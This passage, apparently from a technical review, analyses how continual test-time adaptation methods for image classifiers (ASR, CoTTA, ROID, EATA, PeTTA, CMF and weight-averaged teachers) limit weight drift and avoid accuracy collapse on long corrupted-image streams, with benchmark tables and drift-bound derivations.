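ASR improved scores consistently, with the largest gains on CCC-Hard. Unlike fixed resets, it also improved methods that were already stable. It still worked when corruptions lasted for random lengths of time, with ROID scoring 21.6 per cent on that version of CCC-Hard and 21.2 on the regular one. Lim and colleagues chose the settings using labels from 5 per cent of one CCC-Hard run, the benchmark where the gains are largest, but they used the same settings on the other datasets.

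ASR sometimes lowered accuracy, which the averages do not show. On one CCC-Medium run with slow transitions, it lowered PeTTA's accuracy from 27.3 to 19.6 per cent. Over 20 passes of the four hardest ImageNet-C corruptions, ETA with ASR was less accurate than plain ETA until the eighth pass, then became more accurate and finished at 39.1 per cent against 35.8.

Lim and colleagues also took ASR apart, using ROID and one run at each difficulty.

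| Version | CCC-Hard | Average of three difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 11.81 | 33.91 |
| All layers, every 1,000 steps (RDumb) | 14.06 | 34.46 |
| ASR's trigger, all layers | 15.99 | 35.39 |
| ASR's trigger, last 20% of layers | 16.83 | 35.37 |
| ASR's trigger, last 50% of layers | 20.80 | 37.93 |
| ASR's trigger, last 80% of layers | 19.68 | 37.27 |
| ASR without the recovery penalty | 20.18 | 37.80 |
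| Complete ASR | 21.36 | 38.32 |

Better reset timing accounts for little of ASR's gain over RDumb. With full resets, ASR's trigger beat RDumb by 0.9 points on average, even with the recovery penalty. Resetting only half the layers added another 2.5 points. Using the formula for r added 0.4 points over always resetting half, and the recovery penalty contributed 0.5.

This pattern also helps explain why unneeded resets raised accuracy in one experiment. Lim and colleagues checked each proposed reset against a batch in which all classes were equally common, so that skewed labels could not explain a high concentration. When they relaxed the check and let through more false alarms, ROID's accuracy on one CIN-C stream rose. They conclude that a biased batch produces harmful updates even in a healthy model, so interrupting those updates is useful. It probably also helps that ASR's resets do less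 damage than RDumb's. About 38 per cent of them lower accuracy, nearly the same proportion as for RDumb, but the loss is 2.5 points instead of 11.6, and the model needs 32 batches to recover instead of 214. The finding comes from one stream and one method, and it would not carry over to full resets, which lowered the accuracy of stable methods in the *AETTA* tests.

### Does the signal come in time?

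A reset trigger limits the damage only if its signal appears before accuracy is lost or very soon after. Some signals appear too late. Weight growth, for example, became visible only after accuracy had collapsed.

For ASR, Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between concentration and accuracy when ETA adapts to CCC-Hard. The link is strong, but the sign should be negative, because by their definition high concentration should accompany low accuracy. The correlation was still 0.77 after they removed the largest 10 per cent of logits. Because it compares the two measures at the same moment, it does not show that concentration rises before accuracy falls. The two could equally change at the same time.

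The starting value of the baseline can also delay a reset. For vision transformers, ASR starts the baseline at +0.69, although concentration can never exceed 0, and moves it very slowly. If the two models disagree on half the images and concentration is steady at −5, the baseline takes about 260 batches to fall below 0, and no collapse can trigger a reset until then. A jump in concentration to −2 would not trigger one for almost 1,300 batches. On the small ViT-Tiny network, ROID scored 0.10 per cent on CCC-Hard with ASR, the same as with periodic resets and with none. One possible reason is that ASR cannot respond to collapse for a long time after each reset.

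An early reset also does not help if the model goes wrong again immediately. On a CCC-Easy run with four images per batch, ASR raised ROID's accuracy from 16.9 to 25.6 per cent. With two images per batch, ROID with ASR reached 6.5 per cent. Both results are below the source model's accuracy of about 34 per cent.

### Does the threshold follow the drift?

ASR's baseline avoids the weakness of the running mean in *RDumb++*. The algorithm updates the baseline only when concentration is at or below it, so between resets the baseline can fall but never rise, and a gradual collapse must eventually push concentration above it. Lim and colleagues describe the baseline differently, writing that it rises as predictions become more skewed, which would let a slow collapse raise the threshold.

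The same design makes regular false alarms unavoidable. Suppose the model is healthy and concentration fluctuates around −6.70 by about 0.02. The baseline starts at −6.21 and falls towards −6.70 until an ordinary fluctuation exceeds it and triggers a reset. With 80 per cent disagreement between the models, the baseline comes within 0.04 of the average concentration after about 80 batches, and with 95 per cent disagreement after about 330. ASR would then reset at fairly regular intervals, giving very roughly 350 to 1,400 resets in a full CCC run, compared with 117 for RDumb. Lim and colleagues mark the resets on a plot but do not count them, so this estimate depends on the assumed fluctuations.

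Results can be very sensitive to the speed of the baseline. Setting m equal to φ gave ROID an accuracy of 51.5 per cent on CCC-Easy, slightly better than the published formula, but 0.31 per cent on CCC-Hard. A user who tuned the trigger on mild conditions could therefore choose a version that fails completely on severe ones.

### Is the reset complete?

A soft reset removes only part of the learned error, but regular soft resets still limit drift. With plain gradient steps and λ = 0.5, soft resets every T steps keep the drift below 2 · η · G · T, twice the limit for full resets.

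ASR's partial resets set no such limit for the layers near the input. If the excess over the baseline stays small at every reset, a ResNet-50 can adapt about half its layers for the whole stream without resetting them, and the possible drift in those layers grows with the stream's length. For vision transformers the formula uses a factor of 0.1 instead of 20, so a full reset requires an excess of 5, which is close to total collapse. The early layers may be less vulnerable to wrong labels, but Press and colleagues measured weight growth there too.

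The recovery penalty can also carry old errors past a reset, because it pulls the weights towards averages that include the steps just before the reset, when the model may already have been failing. To measure this risk, Lim and colleagues delayed each reset until concentration exceeded the baseline by 0.01. ETA's average accuracy over the 20 passes of ImageNet-C fell from 36.9 to 28.3 per cent, below the 35.9 per cent it reached without any resets. Replacing the trigger with a fixed interval of T = 1,000 cut ROID's average accuracy over the three CCC difficulties to 7.7 per cent. If T counts batches, as in RDumb, the partial resets or the recovery penalty must be responsible, since full resets at that interval scored 34.5 per cent.

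ASR therefore has no proven limit on drift or on how long an error can last, although it did not collapse in any full CCC run on a ResNet-50. A full reset at least once every T steps, regardless of the signal, would restore both limits if it also cleared the stored averages. None of the methods above includes such a reset. With T = 20,000, a CCC run would contain five of them. If relearning after each reset lost as much accuracy as estimated for ETA, they would lower average accuracy by about 0.04 points, but an undetected failure could still last for up to 17 per cent of the run.

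## Continuous pull towards the source weights

A reset returns the weights to their source values all at once, then leaves them unrestrained until the next reset. Several methods instead pull the weights back a little at every step. These methods need no reset schedule or signal to trigger a reset, and the model does not suddenly lose everything it has learned during adaptation. The pull is towards a set of reference weights called the anchor, which in most of these methods is the source weights. It reduces the effect of useful and harmful updates alike, so its strength determines how much of each remains.

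### Restoring a few weights at random

CoTTA trains a student on targets from a weight-averaged teacher. After each gradient step, Wang and colleagues return a small random share of the student's weights to their source values:

W ← M · W₀ + (1 − M) · W

W₀ denotes the source weights, and M is a mask with one random entry per weight, equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.001, each step restores about 25,500 of the 25.5 million weights in a ResNet-50, chosen at random each time.

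The limit on drift follows from how long a weight goes without restoration. Just after a step, the probability that a weight still carries exactly its last k updates is p · (1 − p)^k. The average of k is therefore

(1 − p)/p

If a weight is restored to its source value with probability p after each update, and no update moves it by more than u, its expected displacement is at most (1 − p)/p · u, however long the stream. For p = 0.001, this bound is 999u. Resets every 1,000 steps, as in RDumb, let at most 1,000 updates accumulate, and about 500 on average over a cycle. The two safeguards thus allow about the same drift, measured in update steps.

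The figure of 999 is an average over weights, and some weights go much longer without restoration. At any moment late in the stream, about 37 per cent have gone more than 1,000 steps without it, and about 0.7 per cent, or 170,000 weights, have gone more than 5,000. Only the student's weights are restored, but each teacher weight is an average of past student weights, so the same expected limit applies to the teacher.

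The original experiments suggest that restoration works as intended on short streams. Wang and colleagues used p = 0.01, which lowers the limit to 99 updates. On a single pass through CIFAR-10-C, restoration cut CoTTA's average error from 17.4 to 16.2 per cent. It raised the error slightly over the first three corruptions, from 23.8 to 24.1 per cent, but lowered it over the last three, from 17.7 to 16.3. They also tested segmentation, in which the model labels every pixel, by repeating four driving conditions (fog, night, rain and snow) ten times. CoTTA's score on fog was 70.9 in the first round and 70.8 in the last, while Tent's fell from 69.0 to 61.8. That stream had 16,000 update steps, about a seventh of a CCC run.

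### Why CoTTA falls below the source model

In tests by Press and colleagues, CoTTA scored 14.9 per cent on CCC-Easy, 7.7 on CCC-Medium and 1.1 on CCC-Hard, compared with 34.1, 17.3 and 1.5 for the source model. In the 2026 replication by Lim and colleagues, CoTTA scored 17.5, 9.8 and 1.5 per cent, and the source model scored 33.9, 16.9 and 1.3. CoTTA beat the source model on CCC-Hard in the replication, but only by a quarter of a point, and one of the nine runs scored 0.20 per cent. TestBN scored 6.8 per cent on CCC-Hard in the earlier tests.

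RDumb stays much more accurate than the source model on the same streams, although it makes about as many updates between restorations. Three differences could explain this.

CoTTA never returns the whole network to its source weights at once. Suppose that wrong updates have shifted 1,000 weights by 0.01 each, and that together these shifts raise the score of one class by 10. A reset removes the entire increase, but restoring one weight in a thousand lowers the score by only 0.01, and the other 999 keep that class in the lead. Restoration isn't applied to the teacher, which keeps producing targets that favour the class, so the next updates push the restored weight back to its shifted value.

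Second, CoTTA takes larger steps. Press and colleagues ran it with a step size of 0.01, compared with 0.00025 for RDumb. With plain gradient steps and gradients of length at most G, the expected limit for each weight is 999 × 0.01 × G, or about 10 G, and RDumb's limit is 0.25 G. CoTTA's limit is therefore about 40 times RDumb's, and would still be about four times RDumb's with p = 0.01. These ratios are only rough guides because the two values of G come from different losses.

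Third, CoTTA as published trains every weight in the network, while RDumb trains only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. In a ResNet-50, that is 25.5 million weights compared with about 53,000. Wang and colleagues saw this as an advantage because restoration was supposed to make it safe. But training every weight also gives self-training far more ways to fit its own wrong targets.

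No experiment has separated these three causes. CoTTA also lacks the filter that keeps unreliable predictions out of RDumb's updates. Some of its failures happen too quickly for accumulated drift to be the main reason. On the class-correlated streams of Hoang and colleagues, its error on the first pass was 82.2 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, against 43.5 for the source model, and 98.6 per cent on ImageNet-C, against 82.0. CoTTA can keep improving under suitable conditions. When Lim and colleagues repeated the four hardest ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times, its accuracy rose from 18.8 to 37.2 per cent.

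### Averaging with the source weights

The method ROID applies the pull to every adapted weight at every step. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, call this weight ensembling:

θ ← α · θ + (1 − α) · θ₀

where θ holds the adapted weights, θ₀ the source weights, and α is slightly below 1.

If each gradient step moves the weights by a distance of at most U, the drift after the first step is at most αU. After the second it is at most (α + α²)U, and so on. The sum of this series never exceeds

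α/(1 − α) · U

With α = 0.99, the weights can drift from the source weights by at most 99 times the largest update step, and with α = 0.999, by at most 999 times. Random restoration with probability p has the same average effect as weight ensembling with α = 1 − p. But ROID's limit is strict because it averages every weight at every step, while random restoration can miss some weights by chance.

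Marsden and colleagues wanted to preserve the model's ability to handle conditions it has not yet met. They adapted a ResNet-50 with Tent on 40,000 images of one corruption and tested it on 10,000 other images of every corruption. A step size of 0.001 gave lower error than 0.0001 on the same corruption and similar ones, but higher error on the rest and on clean photographs. Averaging with the source weights removed the large increases in error and kept much of the improvement. In this test the pull 1 − α was apparently five times the step size. With plain gradient steps, this ratio limits the drift to about 0.2 G at either step size, close to RDumb's 0.25 G.

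The pull also limits progress when adaptation is going well. If each gradient step closes 1 per cent of the remaining distance to the best weights, then with α = 0.99 the weights settle about halfway there, where the pull undoes exactly what each step gains. With α = 0.999 they get 91 per cent of the way. RDumb has no such permanent limit, but it has to relearn after every reset.

Weight ensembling can in principle undo a collapse, which further adaptation alone cannot. A collapsed model has almost no entropy gradient, so little opposes the pull towards the source weights. With α = 0.99, only 37 per cent of the drift from those weights would remain after 100 steps. However, as the predictions spread out again, the gradients return and may cause another collapse.

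On CCC with a ResNet-50, ROID is among the most reliable methods that never reset. In tests by Lim and colleagues, its accuracy over nine runs on CCC-Hard ranged from 8.7 to 17.1 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for the source model. Weight ensembling alone does not explain this result, because ROID also weights images by certainty and diversity. Its loss ignores probabilities above 0.99, which stops the logits from growing without limit, and a second term encourages the same prediction on an altered copy of each image.

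Limiting drift did not reliably protect the vision transformer ViT-B-16. ROID raised its accuracy from 54.9 to 60.9 per cent on CCC-Easy and from 41.7 to 52.2 per cent on CCC-Medium, but on CCC-Hard it scored 14.30 per cent, just below the source model's 14.83. The spread between runs on CCC-Hard was 8.2 points, so some runs probably did well while others failed badly. Adding resets every 1,000 steps raised the average to 25.7 per cent and cut the spread to 1.4 points. ROID keeps its weights within a fixed distance of the source, but some weights within that distance evidently classify very badly.

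### A penalty on moving important weights

Both mechanisms so far pull equally on every weight they adapt. EATA pulls harder on the weights that matter most to the source model. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* adds a penalty to EATA's filtered entropy loss:

β · Σ ω_i · (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

θ_i is one of the adapted scales and shifts, θ_i⁰ is its source value, and β sets the overall strength. The importance ω_i comes from a set of images that resemble the training data. The source model labels each image with its own prediction. The method computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on that label with respect to θ_i, squares it, and averages over the images. This is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, hence the name Fisher penalty. EATA computes ω_i once, before adaptation, from 2,000 images.

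EATA pulls the weights towards their source values to keep the model accurate on clean photographs. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* reports a run through all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions without any reset, in which EATA's accuracy on clean images stayed close to its original level. Tent's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell towards zero after the first three corruptions.

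The penalty's gradient on a weight is 2βω_i times the weight's displacement, so a plain gradient step removes a share 2ηβω_i of that displacement. With the ImageNet settings η = 0.00025 and β = 2,000, the factor 2ηβ is 1. The share removed at each step is therefore the importance ω_i, and drift is limited to the equivalent of 1/ω_i update steps, provided that ω_i is at most 1.

A weight with an importance of 0.001 can therefore drift by up to 1,000 update steps, as under CoTTA's restoration. At an importance of one in a million, the limit is a million steps, or more than eight CCC runs. A fixed anchor bounds the drift of every weight with nonzero importance, but the bound can be too loose to matter. Moreover, a weight that has little effect on clean photographs may have a large effect under heavy corruption.

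### Two replications that disagree

Press and colleagues measured an accuracy of 8.7 per cent for EATA on CCC-Hard in 2023. Lim and colleagues measured 0.82 per cent in 2026, which is below the source model's accuracy. The table compares both results with ETA, which is EATA without its penalty, and with a version of EATA in which Press and colleagues reduced β to 100. All figures are accuracy in per cent on a ResNet-50.

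| Version | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 2023 | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| β = 100, 2023 | 46.7 | 47.7 | 36.5 | 3.8 |
| β = 2,000, 2023 | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| No penalty, 2026 | 43.6 | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.32 |
| EATA, 2026 | 47.8 | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.82 |

The two groups' results on CIN-C and CCC-Hard agree closely without the penalty and diverge only with it, which suggests that the penalties differed in strength. The direction of the gap supports this. In the 2023 tests, weakening the penalty raised accuracy on CIN-C and CCC-Medium and lowered it on CCC-Hard. The 2026 results differ from the 2023 results at β = 2,000 in the same directions, but by larger amounts.

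The most likely source of such a difference is the images used to compute the importance values. EATA's official code uses 2,000 clean images from the ImageNet validation set. Press and colleagues objected that a deployed method should not have access to the training distribution, so they used the first 2,000 images of the test stream instead. On CCC, those images are already corrupted, and the source model's predictions on them are less confident.

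An uncertain prediction gives a larger gradient on its own pseudo-label. If the leading class has a probability of 0.9, the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 0.1, or 0.01 when squared. If the probability is 0.3, the magnitude is 0.7 and its square is 0.49, which is 49 times as large. The gradient on a normalisation weight also depends on the rest of the network, but corrupted images should generally yield higher importance values, so the same β would pull the weights much more strongly towards their source values.

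Lim and colleagues ran all their methods from the code base that Marsden and colleagues maintain. If that code base follows the official code and uses clean images, their EATA had the weaker pull, which would produce the pattern in the table. This explanation fits well but is unproven, because no one has run both versions side by side. The results also disagree on CCC-Medium without any penalty, so other details must also have differed.

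The same tests show that a user who tunes on a short stream could easily choose too weak a penalty, because the damage has not yet had time to build up. On a stream as long as CIN-C, made from four corruptions used for tuning, Press and colleagues got their best accuracy, 47.1 per cent, at β = 100, and only 44.0 per cent at β = 2,000. On the ten times longer CCC streams, the default of 2,000 did better on average because of its lead on CCC-Hard.

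How well the penalty prevents collapse also depends on the sample filter. When Press and colleagues loosened EATA's entropy threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 of the maximum entropy, accuracy fell almost to chance on all the CCC streams, despite the penalty. RDumb with the same threshold did not collapse.

### When a stronger penalty does more harm

A stronger penalty did not help EATA on the vision transformer where it had fallen below the source model. Doubling β to 4,000 cut EATA's accuracy on CCC-Medium from 38.5 to 16.5 per cent.

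With the stronger penalty, accuracy moved away from the source model's 42.0 per cent, so the penalty itself must have been driving the weights to harmful values. If it had only held the weights closer to their source values, accuracy should have moved towards 42.0 per cent, because this network has no batch statistics to make it differ from the source model.

Overshooting would cause this. At β = 4,000, each plain gradient step multiplies a weight's displacement from its source value by 1 − 2ω_i, where ω_i is the weight's importance. For an importance of 1.2, the factor is −1.4, so every step carries the weight past its source value and leaves it farther away on the other side. At β = 2,000 the factor is −0.2 and the displacement shrinks. Momentum of 0.9 nearly doubles the importance at which this instability begins, but does not remove it. Press and colleagues did not publish the importance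 values, so overshooting remains an inference. Weight ensembling cannot overshoot, because an average of two points always lies between them.

Press and colleagues tested nine networks on CCC-Hard, and EATA was less accurate than the source model on three, all three of which were transformers. The largest drop was again on the ViT, from 22.0 to 8.6 per cent.

### A penalty that tightens as features diverge

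A fixed penalty has the same strength whether the model is working well or failing. PeTTA, which Hoang and colleagues based on their Gaussian analysis of collapse, strengthens the pull as the model moves away from the source.

PeTTA measures the departure in the feature vectors that enter the network's last layer. For each class y it keeps a running mean μ_y of the features of images that it assigns to that class. It compares this with the mean μ_y⁰ and covariance Σ_y⁰ of the same class on source data:

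γ_y = 1 − exp(−(μ_y − μ_y⁰)ᵀ (Σ_y⁰)⁻¹ (μ_y − μ_y⁰))

The covariance is diagonal, so the exponent is just a sum over features, each contributing the square of its shift in standard deviations. The value γ_y is 0 if the mean has not moved and approaches 1 as it moves away. PeTTA averages γ_y over the classes it predicts in the current batch and uses the result, γ̄, to set two quantities:

λ = γ̄ · λ₀ and α = (1 − γ̄) · α₀

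λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the student near the source weights, and α is the rate at which the teacher follows the student. (In ROID's formula, by contrast, a larger α means slower change.) For ImageNet-C, λ₀ is 10 and α₀ is 0.001. If one feature has shifted by one standard deviation and the rest have not moved, γ̄ is 0.63, so λ rises to 6.3 and α falls to 0.00037.

Small shifts in many features have a much stronger effect. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features at this point. If each mean has shifted by a twentieth of a standard deviation, the sum is 5.12 and γ̄ is 0.994. The teacher then moves at less than a hundredth of its normal rate. This keeps the model from failing quickly, but it can stop useful adaptation early.

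Another term, the anchor loss, trains the student to match the source model's class probabilities on each image, so it restrains the student's predictions rather than its weights. The table shows the average error (%) over 20 passes with class-correlated images as Hoang and colleagues added these parts one by one.

| Version | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
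| Source model | 43.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| No penalty or anchor loss | 42.6 | 63.0 | 77.9 | 93.4 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = λ₀ | 42.0 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Adaptive λ | 27.1 | 55.0 | 59.7 | 92.7 |
| Adaptive λ and α | 23.9 | 41.4 | 44.5 | 75.7 |
| Anchor loss only | 25.4 | 56.5 | 47.5 | 68.1 |
| Complete PeTTA | 22.8 | 35.1 | 42.9 | 60.5 |

The fixed penalty barely helped except on DomainNet, and even there the model ended far below the source model. The anchor loss alone helped more on ImageNet-C than any penalty on the weights, which suggests that distance between weights is a poor proxy for the model's behavior. Hoang and colleagues tried only two strengths for the fixed penalty, so a much stronger one might have done better.

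The complete method stayed stable. Its error on ImageNet-C fell from 65.3 per cent on the first pass to 60.2 on the twentieth, and its error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 24.3 to 23.0. It also remained stable over 40 passes.

The method is stable but has no proven limit on drift. The preferred version of the penalty uses cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two sets of weights, so doubling every weight would not change the penalty. An ordinary squared distance would also constrain the length, but it raised the error on ImageNet-C from 60.5 to 70.8 per cent. When γ̄ is close to 1, the teacher stays where it is instead of returning to the source. Hoang and colleagues accept that regularisation cannot rigorously rule out error accumulation.

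### PeTTA on CCC

Hoang and colleagues also ran PeTTA for 80,000 steps on a CCC stream where the source model's error was 83 per cent. PeTTA's error, averaged over successive intervals of about 6,700 steps, stayed between 62 and 68 per cent with no upward trend. RDumb's error in this test was 75 per cent, but it was reset every 1,000 images and so had little time to learn.

The 2026 replication by Lim and colleagues is less favourable. PeTTA beat the source model at every difficulty, which CoTTA and EATA did not. But its accuracy of 22.6 per cent on CCC-Medium was far below the 36 per cent in the original test, and the best of the nine runs reached only 27.3 per cent. The cause of this gap is unclear. PeTTA also scored below the TestBN results of Press and colleagues at all three difficulties, but it uses a different form of normalisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of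 its learning.

PeTTA's safeguard against collapse appears to slow its adaptation. It averaged 19.4 per cent on the fastest CCC-Medium streams and 26.0 on the slowest, a gap of 6.6 points, compared with 3.3 for ROID. On the four hardest ImageNet-C corruptions, PeTTA scored 11.9 per cent on the first pass and 12.4 on the twentieth, while ETA, which has no pull towards the source weights, went from 30.6 to 35.8. The early saturation of γ̄ would explain this slow adaptation, though neither group reports the values of γ̄.

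### When the anchor moves

A fixed anchor discourages every lasting change, including useful ones. Continual momentum filtering (CMF) relaxes this constraint. Lim and colleagues describe CMF as extending ROID by also updating the source copy with the current model, an idea borrowed from the Kalman filter. The Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements.

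A simplified version shows how a moving anchor affects the limit on drift. Suppose that each update averages the weights with the anchor at α = 0.99, as in ROID, and then moves the anchor 0.1 per cent of the way towards the weights. If every gradient step points in the same direction, the weights first pull ahead of the anchor, and then both move together at about 9 per cent of the speed that the weights would have with no pull. With a fixed anchor, the drift stops at a distance of 99 gradient steps. With the moving one, it reaches about 10,600 by the end of a CCC run and is still growing. CMF's actual update is more elaborate, but any anchor that keeps following the weights sets no limit on drift.

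On a ResNet-50, CMF nearly matched ROID on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium, but on CCC-Hard it scored 0.89 per cent against ROID's 12.48, and its best run reached only 2.4. On ViT-B-16, CMF also dropped from 61.5 per cent on CCC-Easy to 1.8 on CCC-Hard, where the source model scored 14.8.

Resetting every 1,000 steps removed almost all of the difference between CMF and ROID on CCC-Hard. This fits the explanation that CMF failed because its anchor drifted, provided the resets also returned the anchor to the source weights, as a full reset should.

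A moving anchor helps when conditions repeat and the updates are mostly right. Over 20 passes of the four hardest ImageNet-C corruptions, CMF averaged 39.4 per cent and ROID 38.0, but CMF's gain of 1.4 points there is much smaller than its loss of 11.6 on CCC-Hard. A fixed anchor bounds drift on a stream of any length, although the bound may be too loose to protect accuracy, whereas a moving anchor only delays excessive drift.

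## Weight-averaged teachers

A weight-averaged teacher is a second copy of the network that slowly follows the student, and the student learns to match its predictions. The idea is similar to a moving anchor, which ties the weights themselves to a reference that slowly follows them. CoTTA, RoTTA and many other methods rely on such a teacher for stability. Sójka and colleagues dispute a recent survey's view that the design inherently prevents collapse. Their tests on long streams, published in September 2026, suggest that averaging mostly postpones collapse.

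### The teacher-student loop

Both copies start from the source weights. For each batch, CoTTA then does the following.

1. The teacher computes class probabilities q. If the source model has low confidence in an image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered versions of it.
2. The student computes its own probabilities p, and one gradient step brings them closer to q.
3. The teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's weights θ.
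4. A few randomly chosen student weights return to their source values.

The teacher receives no gradient. It changes only through step 3, an exponential moving average (EMA):

θ′ ← β · θ′ + (1 − β) · θ

Here β is the averaging factor, not a normalisation shift. At the usual value of 0.999, each step moves the teacher's weights a thousandth of the way towards the student's. For each image, CoTTA predicts the teacher's most probable class.

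The gradient on the student's logit for class k is p_k − q_k. If the student and teacher had the same weights and saw the same image, the gradient would be zero and the student would learn nothing. Methods therefore usually alter the image for one of them, so that the student learns to give the same answer for both versions.

### Why averaging steadies the pseudo-labels

Every gradient step contains noise from the particular images in its batch. Suppose a student weight fluctuates around a fixed value with standard deviation s, independently at each step. The teacher's weight then fluctuates with a standard deviation of

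s · √((1 − β)/(1 + β))

which is 2.2 per cent of s at β = 0.999. Successive student weights are not really independent, so the true reduction is smaller, but one bad batch still barely moves the teacher.

Weight averaging delays a steady drift but does not remove it. If the student moves a distance v in the same direction at every step, the teacher eventually trails it by β/(1 − β) · v, which is 999 steps at β = 0.999, and then moves at the same speed. An error that most batches share, such as a growing preference for one class, therefore reaches the teacher in full about 1,000 steps late.

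In a single pass through CIFAR-10-C, Wang and colleagues measured an average error of 20.7 per cent for Tent and 18.3 per cent for CoTTA with only its weight-averaged teacher. Also averaging predictions over altered copies of each image cut the error to 17.4 per cent. The first comparison does not isolate the effect of weight averaging, because CoTTA trains every weight and Tent trains only the scales and shifts. Wang and colleagues also noticed that errors still accumulated with both kinds of averaging. On the twelfth corruption, contrast, this version had an error of 13.6 per cent, compared with 12.1 per cent for a version of Tent that reset at every change of corruption.

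### The shrinking share of the source weights

Applying the averaging formula n times gives the teacher's weights in terms of the source weights θ₀ and all the student's past weights:

θ′_n = βⁿ · θ₀ + (1 − β) · (βⁿ⁻¹ · θ₁ + βⁿ⁻² · θ₂ + … + θ_n)

The share of the source weights is βⁿ, which shrinks towards zero for any β below 1. How fast it shrinks on ImageNet-C depends on the length of a pass, which Sójka and colleagues do not state. Roy, Moulick and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, count 75,000 images over the 15 corruptions. Marsden and colleagues, whose code Sójka and colleagues adapted, also ran tests with 5,000 images per corruption, which gives the same total. The scores are consistent with 75,000 images, since Tent reached 37.3 per cent on one pass but only 15.6 per cent on the 750,000 images of CIN-C. CIFAR-10-C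 has 150,000 images per pass. The table shows the share of the source weights with batches of 64.

| Stream | Update steps | β = 0.999 | β = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, 1 pass | 1,172 | 31% | 89% |
| ImageNet-C, 20 passes | 23,440 | under 0.0001% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet-C, 100 passes | 117,200 | under 0.0001% | 0.0008% |
| CIFAR-10-C, 20 passes | 46,875 | under 0.0001% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C, 100 passes | 234,375 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |

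Raising β from 0.999 to 0.9999 makes the source weights' share of the teacher shrink ten times more slowly. One CCC run has about as many steps as one hundred passes of ImageNet-C, so even the slower teacher would finish it with almost no direct contribution from the source weights.

The teacher can remain close to the source model even when the source weights' share of its average, βⁿ, is small, because the student's past weights may also be close to the source. Any limit on the student's drift also limits the teacher's, but averaging adds no further limit. Once βⁿ is near zero, the teacher is approximately a weighted average of the student's past weights.

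Errors can therefore still build up through the feedback loop between student and teacher. Sójka and colleagues formalise this loop by splitting each student update into the step that true labels would have produced and an error from wrong pseudo-labels. The teacher absorbs this error through averaging. This explains why averaging may not prevent failure, but it does not predict when failure occurs.

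### A frozen teacher with the bare losses

Setting β = 1 breaks the loop, because the teacher then keeps its source weights for the whole stream. Sójka and colleagues call this an intransigent teacher. Its batch normalisation still recomputes μ and σ from the test images, so in the simplest set-up the frozen teacher is the same as TestBN, but the final predictions come from the student.

To isolate the effect, they ran two methods with only their losses, without restoration or resets. The consistency loss from CoTTA trains the student to match the teacher's predictions. The contrastive loss from AdaContrast, another teacher-student method, pulls together the features of two altered versions of one image and pushes apart those of different images. The table shows the student's accuracy (%) on a ResNet-50 with batches of 64. The CCC stream is the fastest CCC-Medium run.

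| Loss | Teacher | ImageNet-C, 1 pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | EMA, β = 0.999 | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency | Frozen | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive | EMA, β = 0.999 | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive | Frozen | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |
| None (TestBN) | None | 31.4 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| None (source model) | None | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |

With the EMA teacher, accuracy began to fall after the second pass for the consistency loss and after the third for the contrastive loss. An evaluation over a single pass would have missed both declines. The student's accuracy stayed close to the teacher's throughout, so the teacher was not an independent check on the student.

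Freezing the teacher prevented the failure in both cases, but adaptation improved results only with the contrastive loss. The consistency loss scored 27.2 per cent on CCC-Medium with a frozen teacher and 1.6 with a moving one, but TestBN, which learns no weights, scored 27.3.

### Four published methods on long streams

The same paper tests four complete methods. AdaContrast corrects each pseudo-label using stored images with similar features, and adds a term that keeps predictions diverse. RoTTA draws its training images from a memory bank. PETAL extends CoTTA with a penalty based on a probability distribution over the source weights. To save time, Sójka and colleagues ran CoTTA and PETAL with one altered copy per image instead of 32. In a separate test on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was higher with 32 copies, but both versions eventually failed.

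The table shows accuracy (%) with batches of 64, first with the EMA teacher and then with a frozen one. The first four streams repeat their sequence 20 times.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 81.8 → 85.4 | 18.8 → 40.4 | 26.5 → 38.1 | 61.7 → 64.4 | 2.4 → 23.6 |
| CoTTA | 56.0 → 68.3 | 52.8 → 35.4 | 50.5 → 39.5 | 45.6 → 56.0 | 8.3 → 26.3 |
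| RoTTA | 82.3 → 79.7 | 13.2 → 32.9 | 43.4 → 39.7 | 50.3 → 56.6 | 1.1 → 21.7 |
| PETAL | 56.3 → 78.8 | 36.8 → 32.3 | 40.7 → 39.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 13.1 → 16.3 |
| TestBN | 79.1 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 54.4 | 27.3 |
| Source model | 56.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 | 16.8 |

With EMA teachers, all four methods ended below the source model on CCC-Medium. Across these streams and a second set of runs with batches of 10, they fell at least one point below the source model in 21 of 40 cases, compared with three when the teachers were frozen.

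The moving teachers did much worse with small batches. CoTTA scored 52.8 per cent on repeated ImageNet-C, the best result of any method in the comparison, but with batches of 10 it scored 3.8 per cent, compared with 27.6 per cent for the frozen version. Batches of 10 mean 6.4 times as many updates, each relying on poorer normalisation statistics.

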